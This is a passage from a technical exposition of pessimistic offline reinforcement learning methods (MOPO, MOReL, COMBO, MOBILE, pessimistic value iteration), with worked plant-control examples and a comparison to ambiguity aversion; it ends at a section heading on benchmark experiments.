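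The bound can be very loose. In the shutdown example, $\lambda$ is 9, so even with a perfect estimate of $u = 0.1$, the penalty cuts the hourly reward from 1 to 0.1. The estimated return is then 1, but the real return is 5.26. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99 times the largest possible reward, so an error of just over 0.01 at a step is enough to cancel any reward the agent could earn there.

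In practice, Yu and colleagues had no admissible estimator, so they tuned $\lambda$. On the standard tasks, they used values from 0.5 to 5 and reported the settings with the best final performance. They therefore chose the penalty's strength partly by testing the agent in the real simulator, which an engineer with only logged data could not do.

### What the learned policy can leave behind

MOPO's main theorem guarantees that the learned policy's real return is at least $\eta_M(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along simulated runs of $\pi$. The factor of two arises because the penalty lowers the score of $\pi$ by $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the model's estimate of its return may already be too low by the same amount.

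When $\pi$ is the operators' own policy, $u$ should be small, because the model learned from data they generated. The learned policy should then do about as well as the operators or better. It should also do about as well as, or better than, a policy that takes the plant to a combination of temperature and pressure missing from the log, as long as the estimator correctly gives a small $u$ there. The penalty depends on the model's estimated error, which often rises away from the data but doesn't have to.

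How strongly the penalty keeps the agent near its data also depends on what the agent could gain by leaving it. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, that a familiar way of running the plant gives a reward of 1 per step, and that an unfamiliar way has a predicted reward of 1.5 per step. The familiar way has a discounted return of 10, and the unfamiliar way has a penalized return of $10 \times (1.5 - \lambda u)$ if the penalty applies at every step.

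| Penalty per step, $\lambda u$ | Familiar option | Unfamiliar option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | Unfamiliar |
| 0.4 | 10 | 11 | Unfamiliar |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | Familiar |

The agent stays with the familiar option only when $\lambda u$ exceeds 0.5, the predicted gain per step. If the predicted reward rose to 3, a penalty of 0.8 would no longer be enough. A penalty tuned for profit in dollars would also barely affect the choice if profit were recorded in cents, which multiplies both rewards by 100. A hand-tuned $\lambda$ doesn't adjust to this change automatically, whereas the $\lambda$ in the theory does because it grows with $r_{\max}$.

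Uncertainty penalties lower a plan's value much less if it passes briefly through unfamiliar territory than if it stays there. Suppose only the first step of the unfamiliar option is uncertain, because it leads to a state where the model is reliable. A penalty of 2 on that step reduces the option's value from 15 to 13, which is still higher than the familiar option's 10. The agent would reject the unfamiliar option only if the penalty exceeded 5.

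Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead and changed the rewards to favor running at a 30-degree angle. The policy learned with the penalty scored 2,531 under the new rewards, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run. A policy learned without the penalty scored 19. In this case the penalty helped the agent go beyond its data, presumably by steering it away from the model's worst mistakes.

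At 45 degrees, the policy did worse than the best recorded run but far better than the average one. At 60 degrees it did no better than the average, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO fails when the task requires reaching states completely outside the data. It is unclear from these results whether the penalty held the robot back at the larger angles or the model gave it bad predictions.

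### MOReL's HALT state

MOReL sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the model's predicted next-state distribution and the true one is guaranteed to be at most some small $\alpha$. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate there. Kidambi and colleagues call the function that classifies the pairs an unknown state-action detector.

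MOReL builds a pessimistic copy of the model with one extra state, HALT. Any unknown state-action pair leads to HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. Known pairs keep their usual rewards and predicted transitions. The planner searches for the best policy in this altered model.

If $\kappa$ is large, MOReL rules out a short crossing that would be worthwhile under MOPO. In the example above, with $\kappa = 1$, the agent earns a reward of 1.5 for the one uncertain step and then stays in HALT forever, for a total of 1.5 − 9 = −7.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that a possible advantage of MOPO's softer penalty is that it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to where the model is reliable.

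HALT deters the agent only if it is worse than staying in familiar states. Suppose the plant is losing money, so every familiar state gives a reward of −0.5 per step, and $\kappa$ is only 0.2. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, staying is worth −5 and HALT is worth −2, so the planner chooses unfamiliar actions that lead to HALT. HALT exists only in the model, so the deployed policy would take those actions in the real plant, with unknown consequences.

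To prevent this, $\kappa$ must make HALT worse than the worst familiar outcome by some margin, because the agent collects the unknown action's reward before HALT begins. If that reward is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, leaving is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, which is still better than the −5 from staying. The planner stays only when $\kappa$ is above about 0.67.

Kidambi and colleagues' theory sets $\kappa$ to $R_{\max}$, the largest magnitude a reward can have. In their experiments, a simulated run that met an unknown pair ended with one large negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the dataset minus 50 or 100 for the robots whose settings they list in full. They found that the exact value mattered little as long as it was zero or negative. Their tasks mostly gave positive rewards for moving forward, so ending the run already deprived the agent of later rewards. An agent that received mostly negative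 rewards would lack this extra reason to avoid unknown pairs.

### The price of staying in the known region

With $\kappa = R_{\max}$, Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model can't exceed its real value by more than a small error. The pessimistic value can be far below the real one if the policy reaches unknown state-action pairs. Until then, a run in the pessimistic model can match a real one. Afterward, the pessimistic model gives a reward of $-R_{\max}$ at every step, while the real environment might give $+R_{\max}$. The difference is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by the time the policy took to get there.

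This limits how much the agent can lose by staying where the model is reliable. Let $T$ be the step at which the best possible policy first takes an unknown action. Apart from errors in the model and in planning, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, returns lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy leaves the known region at step 100, the bound is $200 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 73. If it leaves at step 500, the bound is about 1.3. In the plant, where each step is an hour, step 100 comes after about four days and step 500 after about three weeks. If the policy leaves immediately, the bound is 200, which is the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing.

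The formula depends on when the best policy first leaves the data, not on how long it stays away, so one unrecorded hour on the fourth day counts as much as a permanent move. It also gives a worst case, and the actual loss could be much smaller. But Kidambi and colleagues construct an environment where every offline method must lose nearly as much as their guarantee allows, because no method can tell from the data which actions lead to the reward. Some of the loss is therefore due to the fixed dataset rather than the method.

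The known region also contributes error, because the model may be off by up to $\alpha$ at every step there. The corresponding term is $4\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 39,600 times $\alpha$ in this example. Keeping it below 1 requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.000025. A detector this strict would probably label most of a real plant's operating range unknown.

### Choosing how much to trust the model

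The practical version of MOReL, like PessORL, detects unfamiliar situations by how much several models, known as an *ensemble*, disagree. Kidambi and colleagues use four models and call a state-action pair unknown if any two of the models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold.

One experiment with a simulated hopping robot varied the threshold. Each threshold in the table is a multiple of the largest disagreement found in the dataset, so a lower one means more caution. In this experiment, the penalty was zero and an unknown state-action pair ended the run.

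| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With a strict threshold, the model underestimated the policy's return, and the policy performed poorly. With no detector, the model predicted the highest return, but the policy earned 2,810. The best result came from setting the threshold to the models' largest disagreement on the recorded data, which lets the agent go anywhere the models disagree no more than that.

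Kidambi and colleagues attribute the poor result under strict thresholds to a training problem. When runs end abruptly, simulated returns jump, and the planner has trouble improving the policy. The agent's low return may therefore come partly from failed optimization, as well as from the loss of good options outside the known region. The results come from one robot, so the best threshold may differ elsewhere.

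### What the uncertainty estimate measures

In practice, MOPO computes $u$ from an ensemble in which each model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward. The penalty uses the largest standard deviation across the ensemble. Yu and colleagues designed this estimate to capture both epistemic uncertainty and randomness in the environment, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee.

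The agent should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one well-used setting produces erratic flow, and the log holds 10,000 hours of it. The model can predict the spread of outcomes almost perfectly, so its error is tiny, but the predicted standard deviation stays large however much data is added. MOPO's practical penalty therefore lowers the reward for this familiar setting. An unrecorded setting, however, can receive a small penalty if the models all extrapolate to it and predict little spread.

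Ellsberg's urns illustrate the difference between penalizing predicted standard deviation and penalizing disagreement among models. Suppose a bet on red pays 100, and each urn holds 100 balls. All three models in an ensemble predict 50 red balls in the first urn, but they predict 30, 50 and 70 in the second. The largest predicted standard deviation of the payoff is 50 for both urns, so a penalty based on it does not favor the urn with known odds. A penalty based on disagreement does, because the models' expected payoffs are identical for the first urn and differ by up to 20 from their mean for the second.

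Yu and colleagues compared their penalty, based on predicted standard deviation, with one based on model disagreement on four tasks. The two performed about equally on two standard tasks, and predicted standard deviation did better on the two that required leaving the data. The standard simulated robots move deterministically, however, so these tests could show little of the harm from penalizing real randomness.

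Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single model's predicted variance doesn't distinguish missing data from a noisy environment. They use one part of the model for the environment's randomness and an ensemble for the missing data. They base the penalty on the distance to the nearest recorded steps, which penalizes the agent more directly for being far from its data. Plain distance can be meaningless for inputs such as camera images, so they measure it in a space shaped by what the model has learned about how states change.

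### COMBO and MOBILE

COMBO (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) drops the uncertainty estimate. The paper compared MOPO's predicted standard deviation with the model's true error on the two tasks that required leaving the data, and found that it predicted the error poorly. The earlier MOPO tests were more encouraging. In those, a penalty based on the true error did no better than the estimated one on the jumping task, one of the same two. A rough penalty can evidently improve a policy without tracking the error closely, but COMBO scored higher than MOPO on both tasks.

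The method applies conservative Q-learning to simulated steps. It pushes down the Q-values of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and pushes up those in the log. If $\rho$ is the share of simulated steps spent on a pair, $d$ its share of the log, and $d_f$ its share of the mixed data used for training, then solving for $Q$ as in the feed example gives a deduction from the usual target of

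$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Because $\rho$ counts states as well as actions, COMBO also marks down states that the policy reaches only in simulation.

Suppose half the training data are real and half come from simulating the current policy. For any pair missing from the log, $d$ is zero and $d_f$ is $\rho/2$, so the deduction is always $2\beta$. This is milder than the deduction in plain conservative Q-learning, which has no upper limit, but it is the same however well the model predicts the pair. The agent leaves the recorded pairs when the predicted gain exceeds the deduction.

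MOBILE bases its penalty on how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the value target, $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$. In *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the error in this target is the one that matters, and that uncertainty about the next state gives only a loose bound on it.

Suppose two models predict that a new setting will bring the reactor to 200 and 220 degrees. If both temperatures are worth 100, the targets agree, so MOBILE subtracts nothing, though a penalty for disagreement about the next state would still apply. If 200 degrees is worth 100 and 220 is worth 40, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the targets have a standard deviation of 27, and MOBILE subtracts a substantial penalty. The max-min rule from economics treats uncertainty similarly.

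MOBILE estimates the spread from ten sampled next states. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) show in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such estimates are noisy. The noise slows training and requires larger safety margins, which make the agent more cautious than the data warrant. Their method, MOMBO, calculates how the uncertainty passes through each layer of the Q-network instead of sampling, and it learned faster on many benchmark tasks.

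Penalizing the value target also changes what the agent has reason to leave alone. Suppose the plant's log included the water table's level, but the reward ignored it. If the models' predictions differed about how a new pumping schedule would affect the water, MOPO would penalize the schedule, but MOBILE would do so only if the water level eventually affected production.

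## What the theorems establish about pessimistic choice

Most theorems about pessimism start from the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state, several actions (called *arms*) and a single choice to make. The example of the thousand actions was a bandit problem. The *lower-confidence-bound* rule, which solved it, subtracts a margin from each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest result.

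Suppose arm A has 400 trials with an average reward of 0.50, and arm B has 4 trials with an average of 0.80. A margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trials is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B.

| Rule | Arm A | Arm B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: average minus margin | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |
| Greedy: average alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| Optimistic: average plus margin | 0.55 | 1.30 | B |

A little more evidence could change the pessimistic rule's choice. If B kept its average of 0.80, nine trials would raise its score to 0.47, and the rule would pick B even though A had 400 trials.

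The guarantee behind the rule takes one line. Write $\hat\mu(a)$ for an arm's average, $\mu(a)$ for its true mean and $b(a)$ for its margin, and suppose every true mean lies within its margin. If $a^*$ is the best arm and $\hat a$ is the arm the rule picks, then

$$\mu(a^*) \le \big[\hat\mu(a^*) - b(a^*)\big] + 2b(a^*) \le \big[\hat\mu(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\big] + 2b(a^*) \le \mu(\hat a) + 2b(a^*).$$

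The middle step holds because the rule picked the arm with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best arm, regardless of the other arms' margins. If A is truly the best arm, the loss is at most 0.10. The greedy rule could lose 0.25 in that case, because B's true mean might be 0.30 and A's 0.55. If B is the best arm, the bound is 1.0, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that the argument works with any other arm in place of the best one, so the rule's choice is at most 0.10 worse than A, whatever B's true mean is.

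The theorems use a slightly larger margin, so that all the true means lie within their margins at once with high probability. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss by

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(4A/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of trials, $A$ the number of arms, $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure, and $C^*$ one divided by the best arm's expected share of the trials. With 100,000 trials, a tenth of them on the best arm, and $\delta$ at 1 percent, the bound is 0.115 for 10 arms and only 0.144 for 1,000 arms. The greedy rule has no such guarantee. In an example from the same book, one arm has a true mean of 1 and all but one of the trials, and the other has a true mean of 0 and a single noisy trial. The greedy rule picks the worse arm at least 7.5 percent of the time, however large the dataset is.

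### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to decisions in sequence. Their method, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last of $H$ steps and works backward. At each step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The method uses the logged data to estimate the expected sum of the reward and the next state's value, which researchers call the *backup*. It then subtracts the penalty $\Gamma_h$, which is larger where the data provide less information, and clips the result to the range of possible returns to get $\hat Q_h$. It takes the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state as that state's value $\hat V_h$, then repeats the calculation for the previous time step.

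Earlier values are computed from later ones, so a penalty late in the run also lowers the values of the actions that lead there. If the log contains only one hour at an extreme load, every action in that state gets a large penalty, so the state itself gets a low value, unlike in conservative Q-learning.

Jin and colleagues assume that $\Gamma_h$ is at least as large as the error in the backup, at every state, action and step, with high probability. They then prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

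$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the expectation follows the path of the best policy $\pi^*$ in the real environment. Suppose a run of the plant lasts 24 hours, with a reward between 0 and 1 per hour, and the penalty along the best path is 0.05 in 23 of the hours and 0.5 in the other. The loss is then at most 2 × 1.65 = 3.3 out of a possible 24. Penalties elsewhere may be as large as the whole return without changing this figure.

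The proof splits the loss into parts, including one from errors along the best policy's path and another from errors along the learned policy's path. If a policy were chosen before seeing the data, errors that are as often positive as negative would tend to cancel. But the learned policy is chosen using the same data, so it tends to follow errors that make it look better than it is. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. Subtracting a large enough penalty makes every estimate too low to inflate the learned policy's apparent value, so only the errors along the best policy's path remain.

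No method can remove that remaining part entirely. Jin and colleagues show this for *linear* problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and action. In these problems, the loss of pessimistic value iteration matches the lowest achievable worst-case loss, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the run.

In linear problems the penalty is

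$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a state-action pair, $\Lambda$ accumulates the features in the log, and $\beta$ sets the scale. This penalty can be smallest for an action that nobody has tried. Suppose the operators ran a valve at 40 percent for 100 hours and at 60 percent for another 100, and the outcome is linear in the opening. Leaving out a small stabilizing term in $\Lambda$, the square root is 0.10 at either recorded setting, 0.07 at 50 percent and 0.36 at 100 percent. The lowest penalty falls on the untried setting in the middle, because both groups of hours help to predict it. If the plant happened to vibrate at 50 percent, the assumption of linearity would be wrong and the penalty would give no warning.

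A penalty can also take account of noise without punishing it forever. Chen and colleagues analyze one that is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))}{n}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,n},$$

where $n$ counts the log lines for the pair, and the variance is that of the next state's value. If a setting with erratic flow has a standard deviation of 20 in the value of the next state, 10,000 hours of data bring the first term down to 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that the penalty based on variance achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, while a simpler margin based only on $n$ generally does not.

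Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use a similar penalty and get a loss of about

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} d^*_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h + V^*_{h+1}(s')\big)}{n\, d^{\mu}_h(s,a)}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of recorded runs. The factor $d^*_h(s,a)$ is the chance that the best policy is at that pair at step $h$, and $d^{\mu}_h(s,a)$ is the same chance for the behavior policy. A pair contributes to the loss if the best policy visits it often, the outcome there is noisy and the log has few records of it. In a plant where the same setting always had the same effect, this term would vanish, and the loss would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

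### Covering one good policy

Since the bounds sum only over the best policy's path, the data need to cover only that path. The usual measure of this *single-policy coverage* is

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)},$$

the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. For a single state it reduces to one divided by the best arm's share. The measure comes from Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*.

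The guarantees for methods without pessimism depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy, because any poorly recorded policy might look best by luck. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this is with a decision tree in which every path is a separate policy. With two options in each of 24 hours, the tree has almost 17 million paths, so in any dataset at least one path has a share of at most about 1 in 17 million.

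A pessimistic method needs the log to include the best policy's actions in the states that policy would visit, but those actions may be rare. With $C^*$ at 50, the operators could have followed the best practice on one day in fifty and something worse on the others. Jin and colleagues stress that their theorem does not limit how far the learned policy may depart from the behavior policy. A pessimistic controller could therefore greatly change how the plant is run while taking only actions found in the log.

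Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as encouraging the agent to stay "within the current data distribution," and optimism as encouraging it to leave. That is a fair description of the tendency, but the theorems here bound lost reward and do not directly establish where the agent goes. Showing that the learned policy remains among recorded states requires a separate proof with its own assumptions.

If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still applies to comparisons with policies they do cover, which usually include the operators' own. The loss relative to the best policy can be large, as in Kidambi and colleagues' bound for MOReL.

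The guarantees also require a valid penalty, which is hard to get from a deep network. Jiang and Xie note that a common shortcut, applying the linear formula with the network's last layer as the features $\phi$, invalidates the proof. Another popular method penalizes the logarithm of the ratio between the learned policy's probability of an action and the behavior policy's. This restrains the policy only weakly, because the logarithm stays small even when the ratio is very large. If the policy always takes an action that the operators took once in 1,000 occasions, the penalty is only 6.9 per step, even though the operators' chance of making the same choices over ten such steps is 1 in $10^{30}$.

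### When the data come from an expert

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that pessimism learns faster when the data come mostly from a near-optimal policy. They study a setting with several states in which each choice affects only the immediate reward, such as choosing a treatment for each of a series of unrelated patients. If there are $S$ states, the lower-confidence-bound rule loses about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

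leaving out constants and logarithms. When $C^*$ is 1, every recorded choice is optimal and only $S/N$ remains. With 10 states and 100,000 records, the expression is 0.0001 for $C^*=1$ and about 0.01 for $C^*=2$. Halving the loss takes twice as much data in the first case and four times as much in the second.

The loss is so small with expert data because the rare actions that might mislead the learner carry large penalties. Most of the remaining loss comes from states where the log does not contain the right action. For full sequential problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the $1/N$ rate when $C^*$ is extremely close to 1 and the rate $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ otherwise. They conjecture that the factor $C^*-1$ also applies to sequential problems.

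With a single state, a learner that ignores the rewards and copies the most common choice in the data can beat a pessimistic one if the best arm has more than half of the expected trials. When the best arm's expected share is two-thirds, Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula gives a chance of error of no more than about 8 in a million after 200 trials. The copying rule fails when the most common arm is a poor one. The lower-confidence-bound rule becomes the copying rule as its margins grow, and the greedy rule as they shrink. In the example of the two arms, a large enough multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ makes the learner choose A regardless of the rewards in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the margin is optimal both for data in which the best arm has most of the trials and for data in which it doesn't.

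### Why optimism can do as well in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that these results single out pessimism. They consider every rule that scores an arm by

$$\hat\mu(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of trials of arm $a$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero the greedy one, and a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one. The trial counts are fixed, and a rule's worst-case loss is its largest average loss over all possible true rewards. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a worst-case loss that is smaller by more than a constant factor. Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction.

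The arm with the fewest trials limits how well any rule can choose. With 4 trials of B, no rule can estimate B's mean to much better than 0.5, and 400 trials of A don't help. The pessimistic rule does worst when B is excellent and the optimistic rule when B is poor, and their losses in those cases can be about the same.

This result is compatible with the theorems that favor pessimism, because those theorems apply to fewer problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the best arm receives at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the expected trials. For a moderate $C^*$, this assumption rules out problems where an excellent arm is rarely tried, on which the pessimistic rule does worst, but it still allows problems where a poor arm is rarely tried, on which the optimistic rule does worst. Whether pessimism is better in the worst case therefore depends on whether the data include enough trials of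 the best arm.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is best on every problem. They compare two problems in which the better and worse arms trade places. A rule that leans toward the first arm does slightly better on one problem and slightly worse on the other, so no single rule can do as well on both problems as the best rule specialized to each. As the data grow, the ratio of any rule's loss to the specialized rule's loss becomes arbitrarily large on at least one problem.

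The ratio can be enormous even when both losses are negligible. With 100 trials of each arm, the proof uses two problems in which the arms have true means of 1 and 0, in opposite orders, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy rule picks the wrong arm less than once in a trillion times. The theorem therefore rules out a very demanding standard of optimality, but it doesn't show that pessimism increases the loss much in these two problems. Yin and Wang can prove a form of optimality for individual problems because they use a weaker standard, based on how well any learner could do on a problem and its hardest nearby alternative together, without knowing which of the two it faced.

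The rules differ much more when the data leave out whole groups of arms. If the log contains many trials of some good arms and hardly any of the bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good arm and the optimistic rule a bad one. If it contains many trials of every bad arm and few of the good ones, the results reverse. Xiao and colleagues found both patterns in simulations with 100 arms. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether optimism could help when good arms are rare in the data.

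### How often the data favor pessimism

Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism by counting cases. Suppose there are $k$ arms with different true means. A random set of $m$ arms has unlimited trials, and each of the others has one. The upper bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is then lower than the bound for the optimistic rule with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

For 10 arms of which 5 are well sampled, this is 251 in 252. With two arms it is one half.

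The 252 is the number of ways to choose which 5 of the 10 arms are well sampled, and the single exception is the case where those are the 5 worst. The pessimistic rule's bound equals the shortfall of the best well-sampled arm. The optimistic rule's bound equals the shortfall of the worst neglected arm, since the rule might choose it. The pessimistic bound is therefore lower whenever at least one well-sampled arm is better than at least one neglected arm.

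This condition is weak, so the figure exaggerates the practical advantage. Suppose the neglected arms rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the well-sampled ones rank 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The comparison of bounds favors pessimism because the best well-sampled arm beats the worst neglected one. But the optimistic rule would pick from the neglected arms, and four of those five are better than anything the pessimistic rule could choose. If all rankings were equally likely and the optimistic rule picked a neglected arm at random, the best well-sampled arm would beat it 5 times out of 6. That is still a clear advantage for pessimism, and it grows with the number of well-sampled arms. Xiao and colleagues also compared actual losses in simulations, and the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule was the best of the three approached 1 as the number of arms increased.

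These figures all assume that how well an arm is sampled is unrelated to how good it is. In practice, operators tend to repeat what works, which makes the data more favorable to pessimism than a random choice would. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If five old reactor settings have years of records and five new ones are all better, the log is the exceptional case.

The other defense changes how loss is measured. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. If A is best, the uncertainty in its value is about 0.05, so a loss of 0.3 counts as 6. If B is best, the uncertainty is about 0.5, so the same loss counts as 0.6. After this division, the pessimistic rule's loss never exceeds a factor that grows very slowly with dataset size. For some sequences of datasets, the losses of the greedy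 and optimistic rules exceed that factor without limit.

The weighting penalizes an agent lightly for missing a good arm that has few trials and heavily for choosing badly when the best arm is well known. It suits someone who wants to make full use of the available evidence. But a plant owner who cares only about money would have no reason to mind losing 0.3 any less because the better option was hard to identify. Xiao and colleagues present the result as characterizing when pessimism helps, which is when the data hold enough information to predict the best arm's value.

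Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study a learner that starts with a fixed dataset and collects more data after deployment. They find that pessimism suits a short deployment and that optimism is better for a long one, although the optimistic rule explores too much at first.

### An uncertainty penalty as a worst case

Subtracting a margin is a form of ambiguity aversion in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense. In the two-arm example, let the set $C$ contain every pair of true means within the margins. The lowest mean in that set is 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, so the max-min rule gives the same scores as subtracting the margins. Preferring A is like preferring the urn with known odds. Xiao and colleagues cite this connection as one argument for pessimism, but only people whose preferences already follow the axioms will find it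 persuasive.

For decisions in sequence, the corresponding theory is that of *robust decision processes*. The learner holds a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models consistent with the data and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}} J(\pi,m),$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. As *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) explains, if the set contains the true model with a probability of $1-\delta$, then the worst-case return is a lower bound on every policy's real return with at least that probability.

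Planning for the worst case can be equivalent to subtracting a penalty. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with an estimated probability of 0.9, and to a state worth 40 otherwise. The expected value is 94. If the data allow the probability of the bad state to be as high as 0.3, the worst-case value is 82, which amounts to a penalty of 12. When errors at different state-action pairs can occur in any combination, subtracting the corresponding penalty at every backup solves the max-min problem. The HALT state in MOReL is an extreme version, in which every unknown pair leads to the worst possible outcome under the worst model.

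Penalties with an adjustable strength correspond to a softer worst case. Instead of allowing every model in a set and excluding all others, the learner considers any weighting $q$ of the models but adds a cost for moving away from the original weighting $p$:

$$\min_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}J(\pi,m) + \tfrac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big] = -\tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p}\big[e^{-\theta J(\pi,m)}\big].$$

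Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two weightings are, and $\theta$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose two equally weighted models predict returns of 60 and 140 for a policy. The score is 100 when $\theta$ is close to zero, 92 at 0.01, and 73.5 at 0.05, and it approaches 60 as $\theta$ grows. When $\theta$ is small, the score is approximately the average return minus an ordinary uncertainty penalty, $\theta/2$ times the variance between the models. When $\theta$ is zero, the score is the Bayesian objective, which *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes as neutral toward ambiguity. The same paper interprets uncertainty penalties on the reward, such as MOPO's, as soft robustness of this general kind.

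Jiang and Xie describe a similar pair of methods for learners without a world model. The strict version keeps every value function that fits the data well enough and rates a policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. The soft version considers all value functions but adds a penalty for fitting the data badly, and is easier to compute when the value functions are linear.

### Where the match with ambiguity aversion fails

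Penalties applied at each step don't account for hedging. In the earlier urn example, 30 to 70 of the 100 balls are red and the prize is worth 100. Suppose an agent bets on red, replaces the ball, and then bets on black. The expected total is 100 whatever the mix of balls, so the plan is worth 100 under the max-min rule, the same as two bets on the urn with known odds. With a step-by-step penalty, each bet is worth 30 and the plan is worth 60. That total would require the urn to be short of red balls for the first bet and short of black balls for the second, which can't both be true. Similarly, an unknown property of the catalyst in a plant might hurt production in one hour and help it in the next, but penalties at each step would still count both hours as losses.

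In Jiang and Xie's analysis of linear problems, taking the worst case over whole value functions gives a guarantee for a policy if the data cover that policy's average features, whereas pessimistic value iteration requires the data to cover every direction in which the features vary. A step-by-step penalty can therefore keep an agent near its data when aversion to ambiguity about the total return would not.

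Some penalties used in practice don't always measure ambiguity. Conservative Q-learning's deduction and MOPO's predicted standard deviation can both stay large even when there is enough data to estimate the odds well.

The set of models can also depend on the policy. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker uses one set of distributions for every option. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* warns that a badly constructed set makes the learner more conservative, and considers sets that change with the policy during training. Such a learner is still cautious, but it compares options using different beliefs about the same system.

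A learner that minimizes its largest possible regret, the amount by which it falls short of the better arm, can choose differently from one that maximizes its worst-case return. In the first example, A's true mean lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and B's between 0.30 and 1.00. Choosing A guarantees a mean of at least 0.45 but could be worse than B by as much as 0.55, while choosing B could be worse than A by at most 0.25. A learner that is averse to uncertainty in the sense of minimizing its largest regret therefore chooses B, the arm with four trials. If it may choose at random, picking B 69 percent of the time lowers its largest expected regret to 0.17. Jiang and Xie give an example in which two arms have equal worst-case regret and randomizing between them cuts it in half.

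## Benchmark experiments with the true reward

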